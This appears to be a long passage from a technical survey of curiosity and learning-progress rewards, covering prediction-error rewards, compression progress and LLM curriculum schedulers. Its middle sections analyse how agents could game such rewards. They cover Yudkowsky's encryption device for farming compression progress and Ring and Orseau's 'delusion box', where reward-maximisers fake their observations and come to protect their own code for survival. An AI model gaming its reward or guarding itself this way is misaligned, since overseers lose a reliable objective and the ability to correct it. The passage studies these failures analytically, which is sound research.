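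The theorem also doesn't closely match the algorithm. It averages over many possible earlier models, whereas the error model averages one model's errors over many observations. It assumes noise of the same strength everywhere, which rules out a noisy television in an otherwise predictable room. The proof that a single comparison can be negative requires an old model that fits the data better than the new one, but Hou and colleagues assume that the new one is the best possible fit. Comparisons can still be negative on new observations, as in the example above. The theory does support the claim that, under its assumptions, an informative batch is always rewarded.

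### How well LPM explores

The case for LPM therefore rests on its experiments. The first used images of handwritten digits. Each image of a 0 was followed by the same image again, and each image of a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's reward for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. AMA, a method that subtracts an estimate of the noise from the prediction error, took about 400 steps and favoured the random digits for part of that time. EDT, which rewards states that are far in time from those already visited, favoured them throughout.

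In a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 positions, the agents received rewards only for exploring. Without noise, EDT visited the most positions, averaging 1,276 over ten runs, about seven more than LPM. LPM visited the most when one wall showed random pixels (1,434) and when a random photograph replaced the view whenever the agent stood still (1,340). LPM visited more positions with the noisy wall than without it, presumably by chance, so other differences of about a hundred positions may also be due to chance.

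The clearest results come from a version of Mountain Car with an extra action that replaces the observation with random numbers. The figures are the percentage of 100 regions each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

| Method | What earns the reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | Fall in prediction error | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Ensemble | Disagreement between several models | 91.2 | 61.0 |
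| EDT | Distance in time from earlier states | 82.2 | 53.5 |
| EME | A learned distance between successive states | 89.2 | 32.5 |
| RND | Error in copying a fixed random network | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| AMA | Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| IDF | Prediction error on features the agent can influence | 90.9 | 12.8 |

LPM ranked fifth of seven methods without noise and first with noise, although its lead over the ensemble is smaller than the standard deviation across its own runs (14.6). Its strength is that noise hardly reduces its performance, whereas prediction error on controllable features went from almost the best method to the worst.

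In Atari games, LPM came first in four of six comparisons. Its score in *Space Invaders* fell by 3.9% when idle moves brought up random photographs, while EME, the best method without the photographs, lost its entire score. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare, LPM reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while the other methods needed at least 40 million.

### Progress made and progress still possible

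Bhaskara and Wang's own method also adds an error-predicting network, but theirs predicts the error that will remain when learning is over. They start from the objection that rewarding progress only on the current observation ignores how the update affects predictions for other observations. A model could get worse at predicting one half of the grid while learning the other, and the agent would lose no reward.

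Ideally, the reward would be the fall in the model's error over everything the agent has visited so far. Measuring all those errors again after every update would take too much computation, but in an undiscounted sum of these rewards, the intermediate errors cancel. Each visit then contributes the model's error at the time minus the final model's error on the same observation. A second network, the critic, estimates that final error from the errors left just after each update. The agent's actual reward is the current error minus the critic's estimate.

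Curiosity-Critic rewards progress that still seems possible, so an unexplored corridor can earn reward on the first visit. LPM rewards progress already made, so the corridor can earn reward only after an update has improved the predictions there. In the grid, Curiosity-Critic's model finished with an error of 1.86, compared with 2.35 for random wandering and 1.74 for a version that knew the true noise level. The agent spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half. The comparison did not include LPM, and results from a 900-cell grid may not carry over to camera images.

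### Rewarding the amount of change

An older approach rewards the learner for changing, without measuring its errors. *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) compared 14 rewards and reported ten in detail. In its simplest task, the agent chooses at each step which of four streams of numbers to observe, and a small learner tracks the average of each stream. One stream is constant, one drifts, and two are pure noise around a fixed average. A sensible agent samples the constant stream briefly, samples the noisy ones until it has learned their averages, and then spends most of its time on the one that drifts.

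Weight change, the distance a learner's weights move in an update, is one of the simplest of these rewards. For these learners, it equals the step size times the prediction error. If a learner's beliefs form a bell curve of fixed width, the information gain is proportional to the square of the weight change.

Rewarding weight change failed when step sizes were fixed, because the noise kept pushing the weights back and forth and the agent kept returning to it. Linke and colleagues then let each learner adjust its own step size with a method called Autostep, which raises the step size when successive errors have the same sign and lowers it when the sign keeps flipping. With Autostep, weight change gave the lowest prediction error, 0.108, but two other rewards were close, at 0.109 and 0.110. Rewarding squared error gave 0.292. Weight change works as a reward, then, if the learner stops changing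 when there is nothing left to learn.

A reward based on the change in average error between two time windows did worse (0.124), and the agent sampled all four streams about equally. Learning progress is limited as a goal because a learner that keeps up with a drifting target has a steady error. There is no drop in error to reward, even though the learner would soon be wrong if it stopped learning.

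Adjustable step sizes do not always keep an agent rewarded for weight change away from noise. *Continual Auxiliary Task Learning* (McLeod, Lo and colleagues, 2022) used this reward in a maze with four goals, where the agent had to predict a signal at each goal. Two signals were constant, one was noisy and one drifted. All the learners adjusted their step sizes automatically. The agent settled on the drifting goal, as it should, when it used a method that learned the maze's layout separately from the signals, but it went to the noisy goal when it used a standard method that learned both together.

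Weight change also measures the total distance a weight moves, rather than how far it ends up from where it started. The agent earns 1 if a weight goes straight from 0 to 1, but 2 if the weight overshoots to 1.5 and comes back to 1. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) finds the same flaw in some rewards for changes in belief. In its example, four unknown bits give sixteen possible worlds. The agent can learn all four bits at once, or learn three of them one after another and never learn the fourth. If the reward is the total absolute change in the probabilities, learning all four at once earns 1.875. Learning three in stages earns 1 for each, or 3 in total, so the agent prefers to learn less. Information gain gives 4 bits for learning all four and 3 for learning three.

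Viteri and colleagues proved that a strictly better way of exploring always earns more total information gain if the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent starts by giving each a nonzero probability. With infinitely many worlds, the total can fail to distinguish a good explorer from a poor one. They describe a machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent can check at the start whether it will ever ring, or skip the check and watch. Both choices earn 2 bits in the long run, but while the alarm stays silent, an agent that only watches can't know whether it will ever ring. If later rewards count even slightly less, checking earns more. Calculating information gain exactly is difficult in practice because it requires a probability for every possible world, and Hou and colleagues note that even the usual approximations take a lot of computation and are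 hard to scale to images.

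## Does compression progress hold up as a goal when it is maximised?

Schmidhuber later proposed a curiosity reward that doesn't require a probability for every possible world. It counts the bits needed to store everything the agent has observed. The agent has a compressor, a program that stores data in fewer bits by exploiting regularities and can restore the original exactly. When the compressor improves, the agent encodes the same history with the old and the new version, and the reward is the number of bits saved. Schmidhuber called this compression progress. If $h_t$ is the history up to step t, $p_t$ is the compressor at that step and $C(p, h)$ is the number of bits that p needs for h, then

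$$r_{t+1} = C(p_t, h_{t+1}) - C(p_{t+1}, h_{t+1})$$

Compression progress has to be measured on the combined length of the compressed data and the compressor. A network scored on data it has just trained on can keep earning reward by memorising static. Compression progress is also scored on data already seen, but memorising static doesn't reduce the total length, because every bit removed from the stored data has to be added to the compressor.

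Suppose that each rule takes 30 bits to write down.

| 1,000 bits of data | Old compressor | New compressor | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| All zeros, which the compressor already expects | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Groups of four bits with two copying rules, one known and one new | 780 | 560 | 220 |

In the last row, the second bit of each group copies the first and the fourth copies the third. The old compressor uses only the rule for the second bit, so it stores three bits for each of the 250 groups. The new one uses both rules and stores two bits per group, or 500 in total. Those 500 bits are random and can't be compressed further, so this source can yield no more reward.

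Step-by-step gains on a fixed test add up to the last score minus the first. Compression-progress rewards add up differently because the history being compressed keeps growing. If the agent starts with an empty history and a very short compressor, its total reward is the sum of the bits needed to encode each observation when it arrived, minus the bits needed to encode the whole history at the end. The agent therefore gets the most reward from data that looks random at first and later turns out to be simple.

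Schmidhuber argued that this drive explains much of science, art, music and humour, as well as curiosity. Physicists look for experiments whose results a short law can summarise. A listener tires of a song after hearing it ten times in a row, gets little from one with a completely unfamiliar rhythm, and prefers one with patterns that are new but learnable. In a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, he added that a caricaturist discovers how to capture a famous face in a few lines. A reporter who covered the talk for The New Atlantis (2009) objected that people admire a Jackson Pollock painting itself, not the simple equations that might lie behind it. Schmidhuber chose his examples to fit the theory, so they are weak evidence that people have such a drive.

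### The encryption objection

Schmidhuber also recommended compression progress as a goal for AI. In the question period, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied that science does improve compression but that something else would improve it far more. MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a later talk by Yudkowsky, describes the alternative as a device that encrypts streams of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key. With some invented numbers, it works as follows:

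1. The agent builds a device that picks a secret 256-bit key at random and uses it to encrypt a billion 1s.
2. The agent records the encrypted stream, which looks random and therefore takes a billion bits to store.
3. The device displays the key.
4. The compressor adds a decryption program of, say, 10,000 bits and stores the key once. The whole history now takes little more than 10,000 bits, so the agent gains almost a billion.
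5. The device picks a new key and starts again. The compressor already has the decryption program, so each new round adds only about 256 bits to the compressed history.

The device yields close to the largest total reward possible. A compressor can always store data unchanged, so it needs at most about one bit per recorded bit, and the total reward can't exceed the number of bits recorded. A telescope yields much less per bit, because much of what it records is already predictable when it arrives and much of the rest is noise that can't be compressed. After the first round with the device, the agent learns only keys that are useless for anything else.

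The agent would learn just as little if the device hid the key but set all except 40 of its bits to zero. The agent would then have to search for the key to get its reward, and could find it by trying about a trillion possibilities.

The objection assumes an agent with considerable power over its surroundings, since it has to build the device. It also assumes a long horizon, since an agent that maximises only its next reward would never start building. Suppose construction takes 1,000 steps and earns no reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the device is worth building only if it then earns over 23,000 times as much reward per step as ordinary exploration. With a discount factor of 0.9999, earning 11% more is enough.

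The compressor also has to be too weak to break the cipher but able to decrypt the stream once it has the key. The image-predicting networks used for curiosity almost certainly couldn't use the key, because small weight updates offer no practical way to get from a displayed key to a decryption algorithm. The network would treat both the stream and the key as noise.

Yudkowsky used the example to illustrate a broader problem he calls unforeseen instantiation. When people imagine the consequences of a goal, they tend to think of outcomes they like, but a capable agent searches through more strategies than they can. If so, good behaviour from a weak agent is little evidence that a stronger agent with the same goal will behave well.

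### Charging for computing time

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) analyses a similar example by Steve Rayhawk. A program expands a random seed of n bits into a long sequence that looks random. The agent records the sequence, then reads the seed and needs to store only the seed.

The objection applies only if the agent counts a program's running time as well as its length. Otherwise, a short program can try every seed until one reproduces a stored piece of the sequence. An ideal compressor could have used that program from the start, so learning the seed would not improve its compression.

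Another way of counting adds the logarithm of the program's running time to its length. Looks calculates that the gain is then at most logarithmic in n. This holds if the sequence is about $2^n$ bits long, because generating it then takes nearly as long as trying every seed. Yudkowsky's device can produce a larger gain. In the example above, leaving out the code that both methods share, a search through all the keys takes about 520 bits: 256 for a stored piece of the stream and 264 for the running time. Decryption with the known key takes about 286. The gain is about 234 bits instead of a billion, but the agent could use longer keys. A million-bit key for a two-million-bit stream would still produce a gain of about a million bits.

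Looks concedes that compression progress is meant for agents with limited computing power. These agents can't try every seed, so the objection still applies to them. He suggests weighting the data in advance, with zero weight for pseudorandom sequences and positive weight for things like books and faces. Somebody then has to decide what is worth learning, and the weights have to be chosen carefully, because an agent could encrypt a book it has already read, reveal the key and claim progress on a book.

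Looks's other qualification is that people and many animals discount a reward t steps away by roughly $1/(1+t)$ instead of $\gamma^t$, which can reverse their preferences as a reward gets closer. Suppose they can have a reward of 5 in ten steps or a reward of 8 two steps later. They prefer the 8, because its discounted value is 0.62 against 0.45 for the 5. Once the 5 is available immediately, they prefer it, because the 8 is then worth only 2.7. Looks infers that people prefer art that limits how quickly they can take in its patterns. This may help to explain human taste, but a machine that discounts later rewards only slightly could still build the device.

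### Agents that seek knowledge

Some defenders reply that the example shows a flaw in how the agent is embedded in the world, and that understanding the world is still a good goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts agents that are part of their world with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which only exchanges actions, observations and rewards with a separate environment. An embedded agent can rearrange the world it is supposed to understand and fill its history with objects it made itself.

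This reply is only partly right. The encryption device doesn't interfere with the agent's sensors or code, and the agent observes it accurately. A player outside a sufficiently rich computer game could build the same device from parts inside the game. The objection applies to any agent that can choose the data on which its progress is measured.

A more extreme case is an agent that feeds itself false observations. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers four ideal agents with a "delusion box", which lets an agent replace its observations with the output of any program it writes. The agent that maximises reward uses the box to show itself the maximum reward. If it would otherwise expect half the maximum, it does this once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. An agent whose goal depends on certain observations fakes them, and one whose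 goal is to predict correctly feeds itself a predictable sequence.

The fourth agent seeks knowledge. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* also describes this kind of agent, which receives no external reward and tries only to explore its world completely. The agent starts with a weight for every possible world and tries to minimise the total weight of the worlds that still fit its observations. The box is of little use to it because, unlike observations of the real environment, the output of a program that the agent wrote itself can't rule out any world that contains the box.

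Ring and Orseau conclude that every agent except the knowledge-seeker would use the box constantly. Their argument covers a version that already knows the true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They offer most of their results as arguments, not full proofs. The agents also need more computation than any real machine could perform.

When they also let the environment rewrite the agents' code, the reward-maximiser behaved, under certain conditions, like an agent whose only goal is survival. Once the box guarantees the maximum reward, the agent only has to keep its code intact. The knowledge-seeker also has to protect its code, but surviving doesn't give it any knowledge.

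*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes this early knowledge-seeker as entropy-seeking, and explains that random observations distract it from finding out which world it is in. An alternative agent maximises information gain. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the two goals are the same in worlds without randomness. Orseau et al., in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, show that the information-seeking agent doesn't count noise as information and avoids traps it could never escape.

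An agent with unlimited computing power would gain little from the encryption device, because it could work out the key from a little over 256 bits of the stream. It would then learn almost nothing from the rest of the billion bits or from seeing the key. But the same agent would also learn nothing from a mathematical proof, since it could already derive every provable theorem. Compression progress can reward mathematics because it measures what a limited agent has managed to work out, and the encryption device exploits the same property.

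### When progress is only a bonus

The objection is much weaker against a bonus with a limit. Suppose an agent maximises its task reward plus an exploration bonus whose total always lies between 0 and B. It will then give up at most B in task reward, because giving up more would lower the sum. If B is 5 and the best policy earns 100 on the task, the agent will still earn at least 95, even if it can use an encryption device to collect the bonus through useless discoveries. There is no such guarantee when compression progress is the only goal or a bonus without a limit.

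Developers could also measure progress on a fixed archive D that the agent can't add to. The steps in the middle then cancel, and the total reward is

$$C(p_0, D) - C(p_T, D)$$

If the agent is rewarded for compressing a fixed archive, its total reward can't exceed the archive's size under the first compressor. The agent gets no reward for encrypted streams, because they aren't in the archive, but it also gets none for discovering anything else the archive doesn't cover. This reward therefore suits learning a known subject better than exploring an unknown environment.

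### Does past progress predict future progress?

Compression progress measures what a system has already learned, but a system that chooses its own material needs to know what it could still learn. Schmidhuber and Herrmann therefore define interestingness in *Position* as "the expected future compression progress under further engagement". In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) ask whether past progress can predict future progress.

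They imagine a search for ever shorter descriptions of some data. The length of the best description stays the same for a while, then drops when the search finds a new regularity. They call the gap since the last drop the stagnation length. What the stagnation length predicts depends on the prior, an assumption about which data are likely in the first place. Suppose the best description so far has 1,000 bits and the search has covered models of up to 200 bits.

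| Prior | Data it favours | Chance of another drop | Expected size of a drop, if one comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Short strings | Roughly halves with each extra bit of stagnation | 2 bits |
| Algorithmic | Output of short programs | Also roughly halves, but from a higher level | 400 bits |
| Speed | Output of short, fast programs | About zero | 400 bits |

In this example, according to the formulas, another drop is about 800 times more likely under the algorithmic prior than under the length prior, and the expected progress is about 160,000 times larger. These ratios are uncertain because each probability contains an unspecified factor that can grow with the length of the data, and the comparison assumes these factors are similar under both priors.

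The theory also measures stagnation in bits of model complexity rather than training steps. To convert bits into steps, Herrmann and Schmidhuber use the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time a program of a given length can run before it stops. This function grows faster than any computable function, so most of the running times in the theory are physically impossible.

They therefore ran every program up to a certain length in three simple computing systems, allowing each program up to 100,000 steps. They tested about 120 million programs in a system of text-rewriting rules, 34 million in the cellular automaton Rule 110 (a row of cells that repeatedly update according to their neighbours) and 2.3 billion in a minimal programming language. In all three systems, recent progress predicted more progress, and the expected remaining progress shrank the longer progress had stalled.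 The speed prior gave less pessimistic predictions than in the theory, especially for Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on impossible running times, although the outputs of tiny programs may be a poor guide to images or text.

None of this answers the encryption objection. Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider an object especially interesting when it makes the agent's earlier data easier to compress, as a decryption key does. Their predictions also assume that the data come from a fixed prior, but an agent with the device generates its own data. After ten successful rounds, the agent would be right to expect progress from the eleventh.

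The results suggest that a learner that doesn't control its data should continue with whatever has produced progress most recently. In the theory, the size and number of earlier drops hardly matter. Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that practical methods often rely mainly on the size of the latest improvement instead.

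## Does the rate of improvement on a task show what to practise next?

Many of these practical methods are schedulers that choose from a fixed list of tasks. *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (2017) treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses one of several slot machines and sees only what that machine pays. Here each machine is a task, playing it means training the learner on that task for a while, and the reward is the learner's improvement. Rewards change during training, because a learner that improved a lot on a task earlier may have nothing left to learn from it. The scheduler therefore has to give old rewards less weight and occasionally retry tasks that used to produce no improvement.

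Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, define the payoff as the change in a task's score since the learner last practised it. These payoffs telescope, so a scheduler that maximised their total would also maximise the final scores. But learning to plan that far ahead would take many complete training runs, and they wanted good choices within a single run. Their simplest scheduler keeps a running average Q of each task's payoffs r,

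$$Q \leftarrow \alpha r + (1-\alpha)\,Q$$

where α sets how quickly old payoffs fade. It usually chooses the task with the highest average, and sometimes a random one.

### Noise or delay

To estimate the rate of improvement, a scheduler has to choose how far back to look. Suppose a success rate rises by 0.002 per training step, and each measurement uses 200 attempts. Near 50% success, the difference between two measurements has a standard error of 0.05. Noise would hide the true change over five steps, which is 0.01, but not the change over 100 steps, which is 0.2. But if the rise began 20 steps ago, comparing measurements 100 steps apart gives a rate of 0.0004 per step, a fifth of the true one. Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, show that when a learning curve bends, the expected squared error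 of the estimated rate is smallest for a window of intermediate length.

Matiisen and colleagues' Window algorithm stores the last K scores for each task, fits a straight line through them, as PAC does, and uses the slope as the payoff. Fitting all the scores gives a less noisy slope than using only the first and last, by about 30% with ten evenly spaced scores.

Kanitscheider and colleagues use two moving averages, so they don't have to store old scores. After each new measurement x of a task's success rate,

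$$p_{\text{fast}} \leftarrow \alpha x + (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{fast}}, \qquad p_{\text{slow}} \leftarrow \alpha\,p_{\text{fast}} + (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{slow}}$$

and learning progress is $p_{\text{fast}} - p_{\text{slow}}$. With α = 0.1 and a steady rise, the fast average trails the true success rate by nine steps and the slow one by 18. A rise of 0.002 per step therefore produces a gap of 0.018. When the learner stops improving, the slow average catches up and the gap closes.

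The gap between the two averages takes time to open as well as to close. To compensate for the slow opening, Kanitscheider and colleagues transform both averages before subtracting them, so that progress counts for more when the success rate is low, as it is when learning has just begun. This also suits their aim of learning as many tasks as possible, because they value going from 0.01% to 5% on a new task more than going from 95% to 99.99% on an old one.

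### Bringing back forgotten tasks

A scheduler that counts only improvement neglects a task while the learner is forgetting it. Matiisen and colleagues therefore choose tasks by the absolute value of Q, so the learner also returns to a task when its score falls. This helped almost all of their algorithms when a small network learned to add nine-digit numbers. When one setting controlled the length of both numbers, the absolute-value versions beat the best hand-made curriculum. When the scheduler chose the two lengths separately, the hand-made curriculum was hard to beat and even random choice was competitive.

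Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, point out that a score also falls when the task itself changes, and that the learner should then return to the task. They cite an experiment in which people gave exploratory responses 5% of the time under stable rules, but 40% three or four trials after the rules changed.

Taking absolute values also makes noise look like progress. In the example with 200 attempts per measurement, a task stuck at 50% success would show an average absolute change of 0.04 from one measurement to the next, while a task the learner never solves would show none. Averaging the signed changes first, as Matiisen and colleagues do, reduces this false progress but doesn't eliminate it.

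Absolute change is also unsafe as a reward to maximise. Like a reward that ignores falls, it rewards relearning, but it also rewards forgetting. A scheduler that planned ahead, unlike a simple bandit, could exploit this by repeatedly letting the learner forget.

### Learning 107 tasks in Minecraft

Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI tested their estimator in the video game Minecraft. The agent had five minutes to obtain a named item, one of 107 ranging from dirt to diamonds. For many items, the agent first had to make tools from other items. An item counted as learned once the agent obtained it more than 5% of the time. The scheduler gave 90% of the practice to the roughly 20% of items with the most progress.

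An agent asked for an unfamiliar item is unlikely to find it by accident, so most versions added a bonus for collecting any item on the list. In some versions, the bonus covered only items the agent still obtained less than 10% of the time when asked.

| Choice of next item | Exploration bonus | Items learned |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 17 |
| Random | All items | 43 |
| Random | Items not yet reliable | about 70 |
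| Rises in success rate | Items not yet reliable | 79 |
| Rises and falls | Items not yet reliable | 82 |

Most of the improvement came from the bonus, which raised the number of items from 17 to about 70 when tasks were chosen at random. Choosing tasks by learning progress added only about 12 more. The study did not test choosing by progress without the bonus. It reports one run per version because each run took 21 days on 32 GPUs, though the researchers saw little variation between runs.

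The version that counted only rises was also unstable. For example, when the agent got better at finding saplings, the scheduler assigned them more often, which kept the agent on the surface. The agent then improved at other surface items, so the scheduler assigned those more often too. Meanwhile, the agent forgot how to find things underground, and the number of items it could obtain fell sharply because only 24 are on the surface. It recovered after 1,000–2,000 updates, when it began to improve at underground items again, but the cycle later repeated.

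Kanitscheider and colleagues also explain why they measured progress instead of looking for tasks with intermediate success rates. The agent can get jungle planks only in a jungle, so if it starts in one 20% of the time, its success rate stays at 20% even after it has mastered the task. A scheduler that selects tasks with intermediate success rates would keep choosing jungle planks, but one that selects tasks by progress would stop choosing them once the success rate levelled off.

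### Do people follow their own progress?

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) asked 382 people to guess which foods cartoon monsters liked. Three of the four monster families followed rules of increasing difficulty, and the fourth had random tastes. After 15 compulsory guesses per family, each person made 250 more, choosing a family before every guess. About half knew that a test would follow, and they spent 37% of their guesses on the random family. The others preferred the easiest family.

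The researchers modelled the appeal of each family as a weighted sum of the person's percentage correct over the last 15 guesses and the change in that percentage between the earlier and later parts of those guesses. In both groups, this model fitted more than 70% of people better than models with only one of these two numbers. Of the people whose choices mainly followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought out families they often got wrong.

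The researchers formed these groups from people's choices, so the difference doesn't show that following progress causes better learning. Someone who quickly works out the hardest rule also has more progress to follow. A second experiment supports the narrower claim that people respond to progress. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let participants explore several environments and found that participants were more likely to stay in one while they were learning more from it.

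### What a task's own progress leaves out

Recent progress on a task is a reliable guide to what to practise next only under fairly strict conditions. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) shows that choosing the task with the most expected progress is optimal if all tasks matter equally, practising one has no immediate effect on the others, and practice doesn't change how much the learner can gain later. Recent progress must also predict progress in the next round of practice.

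Suppose an hour of practice on task A raises the score on A by 0.10 and changes nothing else. An hour on task B raises the score on B by 0.04 and the scores on five related tasks by 0.02 each, a total of 0.14. B is the better choice, but a scheduler that ranks tasks only by their own progress picks A. Such a scheduler also can't rank tasks the learner has never solved, because they all show zero progress, whether the learner is close to solving them or has no chance.

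Pappalardo and colleagues use a language model's general knowledge to fill these gaps. Before training, the model reads descriptions of the tasks and estimates which would help with others, and which existing skills would make an unsolved task feasible. The scheduler then gives extra weight to progress on tasks that should help with others. On 256 goals in the game Craftax, this worked best when the aim was to reach one particular goal, including goals on which the ordinary scheduler made little or no progress. Across all the goals, the benefit was modest for an ordinary learner and larger for one that could combine learned behaviours into new ones.

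Training a language model on some tasks can greatly improve its performance on others. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) reports that training on one set of software tasks raised a model's success rate on those tasks from 44% to 74%, and on a separate set it never trained on from 44% to 77%. A rising score on a task therefore shows that the model is improving, but not that practising that task caused the improvement. To find that out, a trainer would have to compare the model with a copy that had practised something else.

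### Success rate as a cheap substitute

Progress also takes repeated measurements, so many schedulers for language models estimate what a task can teach from its current success rate alone. Suppose a model solves a question with probability p and receives a reward r of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is p. Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so the average of r² is also p, and the variance of the reward is

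$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}[r^2] - \mathbb{E}[r]^2 = p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The variance of a pass-or-fail reward is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. It is highest, at 0.25, when p is one half. It is zero when p is 0 or 1, because every attempt then earns the same reward, and group-relative training has no differences in reward to learn from.

*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) uses this variance as its measure of learnability. It shows that the improvement from one small update is roughly proportional to the squared length of the gradient, the direction in which the expected reward rises fastest. It then proves, assuming that certain quantities are uncorrelated, that this squared length is at most the variance, p(1−p), times a second factor, which reflects how strongly the model's answer probabilities respond to changes in its weights. This upper limit means that the model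 can't improve much from one update on a question with little variance, but it may also improve little on a question with a lot of variance. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that the method maximises expected improvement, although the abstract of the conference version says that the theory does.

Their method draws about four times as many questions as it needs, has the model attempt each one eight times, and trains on those with the highest estimated p(1−p). They tested it with three training algorithms on models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights, in five combinations of algorithm and maths dataset. Final test accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points, and the models matched ordinary training's best result in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps.

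However, each step takes longer. With the PPO algorithm, the additional attempts increased the time per step from 220 to 280 seconds, so using 2.5 times fewer steps made training roughly twice as fast. The method also barely improved a model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, even though many questions still had high learnability.

### How fast does a success rate rise?

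Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, calculate the speed of learning in a simplified model in which every answer is either good or bad and a single number, the log-odds of a good answer, determines p. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, and the average update then changes the log-odds in proportion to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A given change in the log-odds moves p in proportion to p(1−p). Multiplying the two gives

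$$\text{learning speed} \propto [p(1-p)]^{3/2}$$

Without the division, the same calculation gives the square of p(1−p). With the division, the size of the gradient still depends on learnability in this simple model, because the second factor in Foster and colleagues' limit equals p(1−p). They argue instead that the division makes the size of the gradient independent of learnability.

*ThinkPrior* (2026) defines learnability differently, as the probability that a group contains both right and wrong answers. The table compares these measures, each scaled to equal 100 at p = 0.5.

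| Measure | p = 0.5 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mixed group of eight | 100 | 84 | 34 |
| p(1−p) | 100 | 64 | 19 |
| Speed with division | 100 | 51 | 8 |
| Speed without division | 100 | 41 | 4 |

All four measures rank questions in the same order, so a scheduler that takes only the top questions would choose the same ones under any of them. But if a scheduler practises questions in proportion to their score, it would practise a question with 5% success about a third as often as one with 50% success under the first measure, and only a twelfth as often under the third.

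The measures no longer agree when the checker makes mistakes. Let J be the share of right answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and let q be the pass rate it reports. Rad and colleagues find that

$$\text{learning speed} \propto J\,\frac{p^2(1-p)^2}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

When J is positive, the checker's mistakes slow learning, but the model still approaches full accuracy. When J is negative, training makes the model worse. An experiment confirmed this change of direction by adding artificial errors to the checker while a three-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to write Python code.

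The scheduler's choice is based only on the reported pass rate, q, which can be badly misleading. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A question that the model never solves then has q = 0.3, so q(1−q) is 0.21, which is 84% of the maximum. The scheduler would select this question often, although the model produces no right answers for the update to reinforce.

### Equal success rates, unequal lessons

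Even with a perfect checker, a task can get a high score when there is nothing to learn from it. Foster and colleagues give the example of asking the model whether a coin that has just been flipped shows heads or tails. The model is right half the time, so the question always gets the maximum score, although measured progress on it would average zero. A teacher that writes its own tasks could produce any number of such questions.

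In *Beyond Solvability*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested whether tasks with equal success rates are equally useful for training. They trained a small Qwen model briefly on 512 tasks and measured how its success rate changed on every task in a much larger pool. They then split tasks with similar starting success rates into a large-gain half and a small-gain half, and trained new models on each. Training on the large-gain half gave better results at all three difficulty levels, in both maths and logic.

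The difference was largest for the hardest maths tasks, which the model initially solved about 0.15% of the time in both halves. Training on the large-gain half gave a peak accuracy of 43.4%, against 33.8% for the other half. These are averages of two runs, and peaks exaggerate the difference, since accuracy averaged over all of training was 35.5% and 33.8%. Still, p(1−p) is close to zero for both halves, so it couldn't have been used to distinguish them.

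Measured gains helped less when Zhou and colleagues used them to weight the whole pool of tasks. Weighting each task by its gain multiplied by its remaining headroom raised peak maths accuracy by 1.4 points over random choice, and weighting by starting success rate alone raised it by 1.2. The main benefit was speed, as the first method matched the best result of random choice after 66% of the training steps and the second after 86%.

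A large gain can also make a task less useful for further practice. *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) compares a question whose success rate rises from 0.05 to 0.20 with one that goes from 0.55 to 0.92. Gain times headroom is higher for the second (0.167 against 0.143). But at a success rate of 0.92, about half of all groups of eight contain only right answers and provide no training signal. The paper's own score is highest for questions that the model no longer fails every time but that have not become too easy. Using it raised the accuracy of a small Qwen model on maths from 37.7% to 39.5%, and the share of groups with both right and wrong answers from 46% to 61%.

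### Does the benefit survive at equal cost?

A larger share of mixed groups doesn't reliably bring higher accuracy. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave every method the same budget of generated tokens (words or parts of words). Their scheduler uses the model's internal activations to predict its success on 24 candidate questions, without extra attempts. The model then trains on the six questions with predicted success closest to 50%, plus two random ones. At the usual learning rate, this raised the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting, but accuracy rose in only some settings, and not in those where the share rose most.

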